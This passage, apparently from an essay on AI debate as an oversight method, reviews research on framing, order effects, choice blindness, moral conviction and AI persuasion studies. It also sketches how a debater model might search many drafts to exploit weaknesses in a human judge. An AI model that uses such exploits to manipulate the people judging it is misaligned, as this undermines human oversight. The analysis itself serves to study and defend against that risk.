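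A difference of a few percentage points between the groups would show that the search had found a bias. The search would have produced errors if many judges adopted the target verdict and then rejected it after learning how the system had selected the argument. Arbitrary control would require the search to produce such errors in almost any case, for whichever verdict the researchers drew.

Repeating the test with ten, a thousand and a million drafts would also show whether there is a limit to how well exploits work. A null result would be evidence of resistance only if the model could predict how people respond to arguments outside its training data.

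## Whether moral judgments shift for irrelevant reasons

If a judge's verdict depends on the wording of a case or on which case the judge reads first, a debater can exploit that without having to search for a weakness. Psychologists have looked for these effects by applying the invariance test to moral cases.

### The order of cases

Many of these experiments use the two trolley cases that Singer compared, here called Switch (diverting the trolley from five people to one) and Push (pushing a man into its path to save the five). A third case, Drop, replaces the push with a lever that drops the man through a trapdoor.

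Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, varied both the wording and the order of such dilemmas. People were more willing to divert the trolley when the choice was worded as saving the five than when it was worded as killing the one. Order affected the answers when all the problems in a series involved the same kind of dilemma, but had no major effect in two other series. They concluded that the effects were "not always large nor did they always appear".

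Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, compared professional philosophers with other academics and with people outside universities, and found order effects of similar size in all three groups. In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), they looked for conditions that would weaken the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and to imagine other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering.

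Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as the midpoint.

| Case | Average rating when seen first | Average rating when seen second | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |

People who had just judged Push or Drop rated diverting the trolley worse, and the average rating moved from the good side of the midpoint to the bad side. Ratings of pushing the man hardly changed. Philosophers were as susceptible as the other academics, although 77% of them already knew the trolley problem and the double-effect debate around it. Telling people to reflect roughly doubled the time they took but did not shrink the order effect. Among professors specializing in ethics, 26% rated the two cases equally when Switch came first and 56% did when it came second. That was a bigger swing than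 among the other philosophers, though the difference could be due to chance.

Some of this order effect may come from reasoning. Someone who has just condemned pushing the man has a reason to rate a similar act lower, to be consistent. But if the same person had started with Switch, they would often have approved of it and then treated Push as a different case. Few people would accept the order of the questions as a reason for either position.

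### "Saved" and "die"

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also tested the best-known wording effect, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1981. A disease is expected to kill 800 people. One programme will save 200 for certain, and the other has a one in four chance of saving everybody and otherwise saves nobody. A second version describes the same programmes by how many people will die. Under the first programme 600 will die for certain, and under the second there is a one in four chance that nobody will.

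Among philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the text described people being saved, and 79% chose it when the text described people dying. Among other academics, the figures were 43% and 83%. By the calculation for invariance tests, at least 47% of the philosophers would have answered differently with the other wording. If only one answer was right for each philosopher, nearly a quarter of their answers were wrong.

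One defence of the participants is that "200 people will be saved" could mean "at least 200", which would make the certain option better than it looks. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this explanation because participants who had already answered a similar problem in the opposite wording gave answers closer to an even split, although they read the same sentences as other participants.

*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants in total, that compared a positive description of a moral case with an equivalent negative one. In experiments that gave each wording to a different group, the average effect was a *d* of 0.50. Small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the journals, and correcting for this lowered the estimate to 0.22. If a question divides people evenly and opinions follow a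 bell curve, a *d* of 0.50 means that the share of people giving a particular answer differs by about 20 percentage points between the two wordings, and a *d* of 0.22 means a difference of about 9 points.

Most of the data come from one puzzle, since 116 of the 243 effect sizes came from the original disease problem and another 91 from modified versions of it. Still, the framing effect seems to be real. According to the Experimental Philosophy Blog, framing research still looks solid, unlike research on priming (the idea that barely noticeable cues sway people's judgments), which has repeatedly failed to replicate.

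### How many judgments depend on the frame

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has argued that effects of order and wording make moral intuitions too unreliable to trust without further support. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, replied that Sinnott-Armstrong had never worked out how often these effects change people's answers.

Demaree-Cotton estimates how many people an irrelevant change affects by subtracting the percentage who give an answer in one version of an experiment from the percentage who give it in the other. In an experiment by Haidt and Baron, a man selling a car lies to the buyer about a defect. When participants read about two strangers first and two friends last, 88% judged the lie to a friend to be worse. When the order was reversed, 66% did. Demaree-Cotton infers that order determined the answers of 22% of people and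 that the other 78% would have answered the same way regardless. In the studies for which she could calculate a figure, an average of about 80% of judgments would have stayed the same. She left out experiments that found no effect, which would have raised the average. She also left out experiments like the disease problem, which ask people to choose a policy but not whether it is right. She thinks 80% is probably reliable enough for a judgment to count as justified until someone gives a reason to doubt it.

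McDonald and colleagues, who include Sinnott-Armstrong, object that a difference between two groups doesn't show how likely a frame is to determine a particular person's judgment, because people who move in opposite directions cancel out. In the car example, 34% of people could have moved with the trend and 12% against it. The difference would still be 22 points, but 46% of answers would have changed. As in any invariance test, the difference between groups gives only the minimum share of answers that changed.

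Researchers can get closer to the true number by testing the same people with both versions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did this for four types of framing and concluded that the results strengthen the case that some moral judgments are unreliable.

Such a test has to allow for answers that would have changed anyway. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 people six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, and asked the same questions again about a week later. Only the characters' names had changed, but 14% of the answers moved from one side of the scale to the other, with rates from 8% to 20% depending on the dilemma. Few of these changes seemed to come from reasoning. In a third round, people who had changed an answer were more likely than others to change it again, and those who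 said that thought or discussion had changed their minds accounted for only about a fifth of the reversals.

This kind of drift matters less for debate than a wording effect of the same size. If people change their answers at random, the changes largely cancel out over many judges. But a wording that pushes most of the people it affects in the same direction produces a systematic error that adding judges doesn't remove.

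### Defending the opposite answer

Experiments on "choice blindness" go further by reversing people's answers. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements. Some people rated general principles, such as whether an action that might harm the innocent can be permissible. Others rated current issues, such as whether the government should monitor email to fight crime and terrorism.

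The experimenters used a trick from stage magic. When participants turned the page, a slip of paper carrying some of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard, uncovering reversed versions underneath. A person who had agreed that email surveillance should be forbidden now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter asked participants to read out and explain some of their answers, including two whose statements had been reversed.

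Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversed answer as their own. Three raters who did not know the original answers read transcripts of the explanations and agreed that 53% of participants had clearly argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. Even when people had marked the end of the scale, they missed about a third of the reversals. Participants corrected reversed general principles no more often than reversed statements about current issues (44% and 50%). People who said they held strong moral opinions noticed reversals no more often than others.

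These people may still have had values. They had a mark in their own handwriting as evidence of what they thought, which is normally sensible to trust, and those who noticed a problem usually assumed that they had misread the statement. But their explanations show how easily people can find reasons for a moral position that they rejected minutes earlier. A judge's fluent defence of a verdict is therefore poor evidence that the judge reached it for those reasons.

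Because Hall and colleagues told participants about the trick straight away, they could not test whether the new opinions would last. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested this in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. They asked 140 people about health care, education and the environment on a tablet, which then moved two of each person's answers across the midpoint. Participants accepted 52% of the altered answers. When they rated the issues again a week later, 41% of their answers on the altered issues were on the opposite side from their original view, compared with 12% on the unaltered issues.

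That comparison exaggerates the effect, because people who were less confident to begin with were more likely to accept an alteration. In a fairer comparison that includes every altered answer, accepted or not, the alteration moved opinions by about 13 points on a 100-point scale within minutes and about 5 points after a week. Among people who accepted a false answer, those who had to explain it moved further than those who only confirmed it. A second experiment with 232 people replicated these findings.

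In a debate, an opponent could use the transcript to expose a false claim about what the judge had said earlier. But the transcript would not protect the judge if a debater persuaded them to restate the debater's case in their own words. If making up reasons for a new attitude strengthens it, restating the case could shift the judge's view without any deception.

### Specific opinions and larger commitments

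In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues tested whether reversing people's answers on particular issues also changes a larger commitment, how they intend to vote. They altered Swedish voters' answers so that the answers put the voters in the opposing political camp. The voters detected no more than 22% of the altered answers, and some changed how they intended to vote.

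Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, tested the idea again before Argentina's 2015 presidential election. In the street version, 56 people noticed 40% of the alterations to their answers. The experimenters then told them their answers fitted the other candidate, and nobody who had named a candidate switched. Some said they felt too strongly to vote for the other side, and others said the questions had missed what they cared about. In a web version that 3,106 people completed, participants missed 55% of the altered answers. Of those with altered answers, 5% changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of those with unaltered answers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

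So the blindness replicated, but its effect on votes did not. Argentina was deeply divided over its outgoing government, which may have made people's loyalties firmer. The web version also moved answers only slightly past the midpoint. American results fall somewhere in between. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback made people see themselves as more open to rival candidates, at least briefly. People can also change their vote without changing their values.

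### Verdicts without reasons

In choice blindness, people defend views they did not hold. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt drew attention to a different effect, which he called moral dumbfounding, where people hold a moral view but cannot give reasons for it. In his best-known story, an adult brother and sister, Mark and Julie, have sex once. They use contraception, keep it secret and come to no harm. Many people said this was wrong and cited dangers that the story had ruled out, such as birth defects. When the interviewer pointed this out, they often kept their judgment but admitted they could not explain it. Haidt concluded that people usually make moral judgments by intuition and use reasoning afterwards to defend them.

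Royzman, Kim and Leeman disputed this in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015), arguing that participants did have reasons but the interviewers had refused to count them. Many people did not believe the story's premise that the encounter would be harmless. Someone who thinks the siblings took a serious risk has a reason to condemn them, even if things turned out well. Once Royzman and colleagues accounted for these doubts, they found little dumbfounding.

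If Haidt is right, a debate judge might keep a verdict no matter how many of the reasons for it a debater refuted. The judge would then resist good arguments as well as merely clever ones. If Royzman and colleagues are right, the judge may be responding to a consideration that the debaters have dismissed too quickly, and an honest debater could do better by finding out what it is.

### When arguments change verdicts

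In *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2012), Paxton, Ungar and Greene used the story of the siblings to test whether people respond to the quality of an argument. Some participants read a weak defence of the siblings, roughly that making love expresses love and more love is a good thing. Others read a stronger one, that disgust at incest evolved to prevent unhealthy children and so is a poor guide to a case with contraception. The strong argument persuaded people more than the weak one if they had time to think before answering, but otherwise the quality of the argument made little difference.

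This is the closest result here to selective resistance, and it favours giving judges time. It seems to conflict with the finding that philosophers who had to pause and reflect were just as susceptible to order and wording. Their pause of only fifteen seconds may explain the difference, but the tasks also differed. Paxton and colleagues' participants had an argument to examine. Readers of the disease problem get no sign that the wording affects their answer, so they can think hard about the right considerations and still start from a slanted description. An opponent who offers the other description might therefore help a judge more than extra time would.

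Arguments can also change people's general moral principles. Horne, Powell and Hummel, in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (2015), used the case of a surgeon who could save five patients by killing a healthy person for the organs. Considering this one case made people less willing to endorse the rule that one should always do whatever saves the most lives. Philosophers would call this good reasoning, since the case conflicts with the rule. But a debater could misuse this method by showing the judge only the cases that count against the other side's principle.

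In *Reasons Probably Won't Change Your Mind* (Stanley and colleagues, 2018), by contrast, participants decided what to do in a moral dilemma, read reasons for and against their choice, and then decided again. They rarely switched, and they tended to think better of the reasons that supported their first choice. A debate judge who forms a view early could behave similarly, and whatever shaped that view would then matter more than the rest of the debate.

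These experiments are more compatible than they seem. Paxton and colleagues' participants read an argument before giving a verdict, whereas Stanley and colleagues' participants had already committed to one. A person can also come to hold a rule less firmly without reversing a decision about any particular case. The experiments together suggest that reasons influence people more before they have taken a side, but the studies differed in too many other ways to establish this.

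### Unfamiliar dilemmas or deeply held values

Most of the evidence on order and wording comes from cases that hardly anyone has encountered and that many people find difficult. In the trolley problems, order had less effect on the clearer case, shifting ratings of Push by a *d* of 0.18 and ratings of Switch by 0.62. In another study that Demaree-Cotton reviews, 46% of people found it acceptable to push the man in one order and 48% in the other. She also cites research outside ethics in which framing effects shrank or disappeared when people held strong attitudes, such as about abortion, and she expects the same for everyday moral questions.

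The results for general principles are mixed. In 2012, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of the cases affected whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. In one order 62% accepted it, and in the other 46% did. In their larger experiment three years later, the figures were 59% and 62%, so the effect did not replicate. But that experiment did find an effect on another principle. Of the philosophers who had read the Drop case, 32% said that harming someone face to face is better than harming them less personally, compared with 22% of those who had read the Push case.

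Dabbagh, in *Intuitions about moral relevance*, discusses a study that asked people which features of a case matter morally, and framing did not affect their answers. If this holds up, people's views about what counts as a reason may be more stable than the verdicts they reach by weighing several reasons. That would fit Dai's suggestion that an attack can distort a judge's understanding of the situation without changing the judge's values.

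Irrelevant features clearly bias moral verdicts and sometimes cause errors, but none of these experiments came close to letting researchers produce any verdict they wanted. The evidence that such features change people's values is much weaker. Choice blindness experiments did find the effect for general principles, but only by deceiving people about their own answers, and people who don't notice that a principle has been reversed haven't necessarily given it up. These studies also didn't measure moral conviction, so they don't show whether people who see a question as a matter of fundamental right and wrong would be harder to sway.

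### Adding small effects together

These experiments usually change one feature at a time. A debater controls the order, the wording, the examples and much else, so small effects might add up. Demaree-Cotton raised this objection to her own figure of 80% and found no research on it. Seven years later, McDonald and colleagues still listed it as an open question.

The answer depends on who is susceptible. Suppose five features each determine the verdicts of 20% of people.

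- If the five effects are independent, only 0.8⁵ of people, or 33%, are unaffected by all of them. The other 67% would answer differently if the debater changed the right feature.
- If the same 20% of people are susceptible every time, the other 80% remain unaffected however many features the debater uses.

If five effects with a *d* of 0.22 added up, they would shift opinion in an evenly divided group to about 86% in favour. If they overlapped completely, the figure would be 59%, the same as for one effect. The true figure is probably in between, and it could differ between kinds of effect.

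An automated search could find the descriptions of a case that best combine whichever of these effects add up. Ten features with two settings each allow 1,024 versions of the same case, all of them true. No human advocate could test them all, but an AI system could try them on a model of the judge. The opponent can use the same techniques, however. When Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants saw a second problem with the opposite wording, their answers moved towards an even split. Always presenting both descriptions in a debate might therefore weaken the effect, though the first could keep some advantage.

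### An experiment on combined effects

Researchers could settle much of this with one large experiment that used the same judges throughout. Beforehand, the judges would say which features of a case should make no difference and which general standards they accept. The cases would range from ones nearly everyone agrees on, such as refusing ventilators to patients of one religion, to contested ones, such as giving priority to the young.

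Judges would see a case in two forms several weeks apart, with one, three or ten irrelevant features set to favour the same verdict. Some would instead see the same form twice, to measure how much verdicts change when the case does not. Others would also hear an opponent redescribe the case. Finally, the researchers would ask about the general standards again and show the judges how their answers had varied.

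If ten irrelevant features together moved verdicts no further than one did, developers could mostly handle the small effects by describing each case in more than one way. If the effects added up on contested cases but didn't change verdicts on nearly unanimous ones, debate would be least trustworthy on the questions people most need help with. The worst result for debate would be if verdicts on nearly unanimous cases were reversed despite an opponent's reply, and judges disowned the new verdicts once they saw how the reversal had happened.

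## How far moral conviction protects against persuasion

A judge may oppose an age limit on who gets a ventilator because it seems impractical or deeply wrong. Many psychologists would expect the moral opposition to be harder to change by argument. If so, debaters might sway people on questions that matter little to those people but struggle to change their firmest moral views.

### Strong attitudes and moral ones

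*Confronting Core Issues* (Velez and Liu, 2024) lists four marks of a strong attitude: it resists change, lasts over time, affects judgment and affects behaviour. Strong attitudes resist persuasion by this definition, so researchers measure other features, such as how certain people are and how important they find the issue, and test whether these predict resistance.

Moral conviction is a person's sense that an attitude rests on fundamental right and wrong. Researchers measure it by asking people about their attitudes. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) gives typical questions, such as how much someone's feelings about an issue are connected to their core moral beliefs, with answers from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much). This lets each person decide what counts as moral. Skitka and colleagues criticize a study of the 2004 US presidential election for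 treating abortion as a moral issue and the Iraq war as a non-moral one without asking voters how they saw either.

Moral conviction overlaps with importance and certainty, but people can have one without the others. Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka (2012), in *Opposing torture*, give the example of someone who hates the idea of eating insects and cares a lot about never doing it, but doesn't think it immoral. According to Skitka and colleagues, work by Skitka, Bauman and Sargis in 2005 showed that conviction and the other features can predict the same outcome in opposite directions. People with stronger moral convictions also preferred more distance from those who disagreed with them, and sat farther away.

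These questions measure only how people see their own attitudes, and similar self-descriptions did not predict who noticed that their answers had been reversed in the choice blindness experiment by Hall and colleagues. Conviction is also specific to an issue, so a judge could stop seeing age limits as a moral matter and still believe that every life has an equal claim to rescue.

### Torture and a group of peers

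Aramovich and colleagues recruited psychology students who opposed harsh interrogation of suspected terrorists, including waterboarding. Each student expected to discuss the issue with four other people after everyone had shared an opinion on screen, but the researchers had invented the other four. The real student always answered last. Some students saw all four support the techniques, while the rest saw three support them and one slightly oppose them. The students then gave their opinion again in private.

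Students rated their opinions from −3 (strongly oppose) to +3 (strongly support). Among the 163 who did not suspect the trick, the average rating was −2.28 beforehand, −0.20 in front of the group, and −0.23 in private. Eighty percent expressed less opposition than before, although nobody had given them any arguments.

Moral conviction predicted resistance after Aramovich and colleagues controlled for certainty, importance and religious conviction. Each extra point on the five-point conviction scale was associated with 0.32 points less movement. But conviction explained only an additional 2% of the variation in students' answers. The average student had a conviction score of 3.7 and moved by about 2.1 points. An otherwise average student with the maximum score of 5 would still have moved by an estimated 1.7 points.

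Having an ally made more difference than conviction did. When one group member was slightly opposed, students moved 0.86 points less, the same reduction as from 2.7 more points of conviction. A judge who starts out on one side of a debate always has an ally, because one of the debaters defends that side.

The experiment had no comparison group without a majority, so the majority may not have caused all of the movement. When researchers select people who all hold one side of an issue, their later answers tend to drift back towards the middle. This drift is unlikely to explain a shift of two whole points, but it could explain part of the link with conviction if people with strong convictions give steadier answers even when nobody is trying to influence them.

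People's views are slightly more stable over time on issues they see as strongly moral. Psychologists asked 1,395 people about 19 topics, including alcohol, gun control and Donald Trump, and asked again between a few days and two months later. If two people's first answers are 10 points apart, their later answers will be about 8.5 points apart on average when both see the issue as strongly moral, and about 7.3 when both see it as only weakly moral.

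The link between moral conviction and resistance to persuasion varied by topic. It was clear for Donald Trump and same-sex marriage, too weak to be certain for affirmative action and the police, and reversed for coffee. Resistance depended on whether a particular person saw the topic as moral, and the link was no stronger for topics that most people see as moral.

People with strong convictions may also hear fewer challenges, since they avoid those who disagree. A debate would take that protection away.

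### Courts and other authorities

In 2006 the US Supreme Court ruled, in *Gonzales v. Oregon*, that states could decide whether to legalize physician-assisted suicide. Skitka, Bauman and Lytle compared people's opinions of the Court before the ruling with their reactions afterwards. They found that moral conviction about assisted suicide was a better predictor of whether people accepted the decision than their earlier opinion of the Court. Opponents of assisted suicide with strong moral convictions thought the ruling unfair and not binding, regardless of how legitimate they had considered the Court. Other researchers found the same after the Court's ruling on same-sex marriage.

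The Court could have decided the case without trying to change anyone's mind about assisted suicide, so people who rejected its ruling did not necessarily resist an argument. The result may be better evidence of how people would react to a debate's verdict. In another experiment that Skitka and colleagues describe, participants were more likely to steal the researchers' pen after reading about a legal decision that went against their moral convictions. People who strongly believe that age must not count might likewise lose respect for debate if it endorsed an age limit, even if they had considered the procedure fair.

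Skitka and colleagues conclude that moral convictions seem to "inoculate" people against authority and peer pressure. The torture experiment supports a much weaker claim, since even students with the strongest convictions probably gave up much of their opposition within minutes. Aramovich and colleagues also mention earlier research in which students with strong convictions said they would speak out against a majority, but did so no more often than other students when given the chance.

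### Why conviction might make people resist

Moral conviction may protect against persuasion because people experience their convictions as facts. Skitka and colleagues report a correlation of 0.50, across 21 issues, between the strength of people's conviction and how objectively true they thought their position was. Someone who regards "age must not count" as a fact has little reason to care how many people disagree. But people change their minds about facts when they see evidence, so this mechanism should protect a judge better against majority opinion than against an argument.

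Emotion may also contribute to this resistance. Supporters and opponents of the Iraq war felt more strongly about it if they held their position with moral conviction, and strong convictions go with greater physical arousal, measured by how well the skin conducts electricity. Conviction and emotion influence each other, because strong emotions also predict later increases in conviction. A debater who made a judge angry about an issue might therefore strengthen the judge's moral conviction about it, and perhaps make the judge's view harder for the opponent to change.

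People may resist giving up a moral conviction because doing so would feel worse than changing another opinion. Aramovich and colleagues expect people who give one up to feel ashamed or guilty, or to feel that they have betrayed themselves, but their experiment did not measure these feelings.

Finally, people may resist persuasion by arguing back. Velez and Liu showed participants short arguments about the political issue they cared about most and asked them to write down their thoughts. About 9% of the responses disparaged the arguments when all the arguments supported the participant's view, compared with 25% when all the arguments opposed it. Participants with stronger attitudes also rated opposing arguments as weaker. A judge who argues back may find a real flaw, but may also think of objections to a sound argument.

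Any of these mechanisms could make a judge resist good arguments as much as bad ones. Debate needs judges who resist bad arguments more than good ones, but neither the torture experiment nor the studies of stability compared sound arguments with unsound ones.

### A label that hardens attitudes

Most of this evidence cannot show that moral conviction causes resistance, because researchers cannot randomly assign long-held convictions, and people with strong convictions may differ from others in many ways. The psychologist Andrew Luttrell and three colleagues partly avoided this problem by changing only whether people believed that one of their attitudes was moral.

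Luttrell (2016), in *Making It Moral*, describes how this worked with 73 students:

1. The students wrote down their thoughts about recycling.
2. They received what they took to be a computer's analysis of what they had written. A random half learned that their thoughts reflected moral beliefs, and the other half that their thoughts reflected practical concerns. The researchers had chosen the feedback in advance.
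3. Everyone reported an attitude towards recycling, read an essay against it, and reported the attitude again.

The label did not affect what students thought of recycling before they read the essay, but those with the moral label changed their minds less after reading it. The essay might have appealed mainly to practical concerns, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 100 adults and an essay that also made moral arguments. The moral label again increased resistance.

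In a further experiment, 138 students considered an invented proposal for a compulsory final exam. The moral label did not change how much they liked the proposal, but it made their willingness to act, for example by signing a petition, match their opinion more closely.

Richard Petty, one of the researchers, says in Ohio State University's *To strengthen an opinion, simply say it is based on morality* (2016) that labelling a belief as moral will instantly strengthen nearly any belief. That is a broad claim to base on studies of recycling and an exam. The recycling experiments were small and compared the moral label only with a practical one. They had no unlabelled group, so they cannot rule out that the practical label weakened people's attitudes.

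If the effect is real, debaters could use it to protect a judge's first impression. Luttrell suggests that a lawyer might protect jurors' reactions from later information by telling them that those reactions reflect their core moral principles. In a debate, whichever side the judge already favoured could do the same, which would make the judge less open to the opponent, even if the opponent was right.

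### Moral arguments against moral attitudes

When people base an opinion on what they think is right, practical objections may not address their reasons for holding it. Luttrell, Philipp-Muller and Petty tested this idea in *Challenging Moral Attitudes With Moral Messages* (2019). One of their studies, which Luttrell summarizes for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, involved hundreds of people who wanted the United States to legalize marijuana, some for moral reasons and others for non-moral ones.

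The researchers randomly assigned participants to read one of two essays opposing legalization. The moral essay argued that legalization would unfairly harm marginalized groups and create exploitative industries. The practical essay argued that it would be expensive and hard to regulate. Overall, the two essays were about equally convincing.

Among people who read the practical essay, those who saw legalization as a moral issue changed their minds less, as in earlier research. This was not true among people who read the moral essay. The moral essay persuaded people who had moral reasons for their views more than the practical essay did, while people without such reasons found the practical essay at least as persuasive as the moral one. A study of attitudes to recycling found the same.

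The moral arguments that persuaded people were not always good. The essay against recycling claimed, among other things, that fumes from the process killed pets, and participants saw no reply to the essay.

The result shows only that moral arguments worked better than practical ones on people with moral attitudes. It does not show that these people were easier to persuade than everyone else. The researchers also measured how moral each person's attitudes were rather than assigning this at random.

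The earlier recycling experiment seems to conflict with this, because the moral label made people more resistant even to an essay that contained moral arguments. But that essay also contained practical arguments, and people had received the label only minutes earlier. A moral view that someone has held for years may rest on reasons that a moral argument can address.

Moral conviction may therefore change which arguments a judge is vulnerable to, as well as making the judge less vulnerable overall. For example, a judge who thinks age limits for ventilators are wrong because every patient has an equal claim probably won't be persuaded by figures on cost and staffing. A debater might do better by presenting the fair innings argument as a requirement of equal concern. This could be an honest argument that deserves to persuade the judge, or an exploit that uses the language of equality to win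 agreement.

### The issue a person cares about most

Many persuasion experiments use topics that participants may not care much about. Velez and Liu avoided this by asking people to name a political issue they cared deeply about and state their position on it. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, turned each answer into a survey question and wrote arguments about it. The answers covered 66 topics.

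Participants held these opinions firmly. In one of the five experiments, their agreement with their own position averaged 6.76 out of 7, their certainty averaged 96 out of 100, and 76% had held the view for more than four years. In the first two experiments, one-sentence counterarguments barely changed how strongly people agreed with their original views, but slightly reduced their certainty in some conditions.

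A longer argument had a larger effect in the third experiment, for which Velez and Liu recruited 2,000 people. A randomly chosen group read a passionate but civil paragraph against their position, written by a newer version of the model, while the others read an unrelated text. The paragraph lowered agreement by 0.51 points on the seven-point scale. The drop was larger among people who knew more about politics.

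This sample may have included people with weaker views, since its answers varied more. The drop equals 0.26 standard deviations, which implies a standard deviation of about 2 points in the comparison group, compared with 0.78 in the previous experiment. Some participants may have disagreed with the model's wording of their opinion. Others may have answered carelessly, but the effect was similar among attentive and inattentive participants.

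Velez and Liu then had the model attack people's positions with hostile, emotional language. Most participants were already near the top of the agreement scale, so the researchers used new questions about what costs participants would bear for their position and how willing they were to defend it publicly. Among 2,017 people, the hostile paragraph raised both measures by nearly 0.2 points. When the study was repeated with 1,922 people, willingness to bear costs rose again, but willingness to defend the position did not. Participants who instead read a civil argument became 0.22 points less willing to defend their position.

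This backlash against hostility would do little to protect a judge from a skilled debater. Hostility loses support, so training that rewards winning should teach debaters to be civil. The backlash also doesn't depend on whether an argument is sound, so it can turn a judge against a rude debater who is right.

Velez and Liu measured importance and certainty but not moral conviction, and people can care deeply about an issue out of self-interest or group loyalty. Their results show that a tailored argument can somewhat weaken an important attitude, but not that it can reverse the attitude or change the values behind it.

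### What a longer search might do

None of these experiments selected the best argument from many drafts. Aramovich and colleagues used no arguments, Luttrell and colleagues used fixed essays, and the language model wrote arguments for each participant without testing which draft worked best. The toy model of a debater who chooses the most persuasive of *n* drafts shows why this matters.

Suppose that a judge with little conviction gives way when an argument's persuasiveness exceeds 2, and a judge with strong conviction only when it exceeds 4 (both thresholds are invented). The best of ten drafts has an expected persuasiveness of 2.2, so it would usually fail against the judge with strong conviction. The best of 1,000 drafts has an expected persuasiveness of 4.6, enough on average to move both judges. An experiment with ten drafts would make conviction look like good protection, even though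 it only increases the number of drafts the debater needs.

Ignoring one kind of argument would help even less. Suppose half of the 1,000 drafts make practical arguments and the judge dismisses that half. The best of the remaining 500 still has an expected persuasiveness of 4.3, compared with 4.6 for the best of all 1,000.

Conviction could also limit how far argument can persuade people. Some judges might never approve of refusing ventilators to patients of one religion, whatever anyone said, so writing more drafts of the argument would make no difference.

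### Testing conviction against a search

Researchers would have to vary both conviction and the strength of the search to tell these possibilities apart. They could ask each judge to name two issues that feel equally important and certain to the judge, only one of which the judge sees as moral. Comparing each judge's responses on the two issues would rule out differences between people, such as political knowledge, as an explanation. Other judges would consider an unfamiliar policy that is randomly given a moral label, a practical label or no label. This would isolate the effect of believing that an attitude is moral.

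The search could work as in the crocodile test for verdicts, with judges reading a randomly chosen draft, the best of ten or the best of 1,000. But these drafts would include both moral and practical arguments, and some would contain a false claim or logical mistake that the researchers had identified beforehand. A comparison group would read nothing relevant, to measure how much views change without the arguments.

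If judges moved less on their moral issue than on the other one after reading a single draft, but equally far after reading the best of 1,000, conviction would only have increased the number of drafts the model needed to persuade them. If the difference remained however many drafts the model tried, that would suggest that conviction limits how far argument can move them. It matters just as much whether judges resist sound and flawed arguments equally. Conviction would help debate if it made them resist mainly the flawed ones. If they resisted both equally, they would be harder to persuade but no better at choosing the right winner.

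## How much stronger persuaders move opinions

Tens of thousands of people have taken part in trials where a language model tries to change their minds. Some models were small and weak and others beat champion debaters, so researchers can compare how far opinions move as the persuader gets stronger. The main question for AI debate is whether the effect keeps growing or levels off.

If moral judgment has heavy-tailed exploitable weaknesses, effects should keep growing as persuaders search harder for persuasive arguments. In that case, false positions should also gain at least as much as true ones, and even entrenched views should eventually change. If people resist persuasion, effects should level off, and do so sooner for firmly held views. The view that a changed value cannot be an error doesn't predict either pattern, because it concerns how to describe a change after it happens.

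The curve alone cannot show whether exploits have a ceiling. In the toy model, a longer search makes the winning argument more persuasive even when they do. A flat curve wouldn't prove there is a ceiling either, since nobody can move past the end of a 100-point scale.

### Size, training and prompts

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The average condition moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The table shows how much each improvement to the persuader added.

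| Change to the persuader | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in training | 1.59 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | 3.50 |
| A second model choosing each reply (open models) | 2.32 |
| A second model choosing each reply (commercial models) | 0.63 |
| A prompt to rely on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Information about the participant | 0.43 |

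In the first row, persuasiveness keeps rising with computing power, but each further point takes more computing power than the last. At that rate, another 10 points would take about two million times as much. Later training matters more than added computing power. The two versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, are probably the same size, yet they differ in persuasiveness by more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

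The "second model" rows most closely resemble the optimizer Dai worries about. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's opinion. At each turn the persuader wrote 12 possible replies, or 20 in the last experiment, and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o. Commercial models gained much less, perhaps because their possible replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

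Personalization had little effect, which seems to contradict an earlier experiment by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that GPT-4 succeeded 64.4% of the time in that experiment when it had personal information about its opponent. But GPT-4 was compared with human persuaders who lacked this information, so both the persuader and the access to personal information differed. Argyle and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages had little advantage over a single generic one.

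Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the best combination of model, training and prompt would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

### Many claims, some of them false

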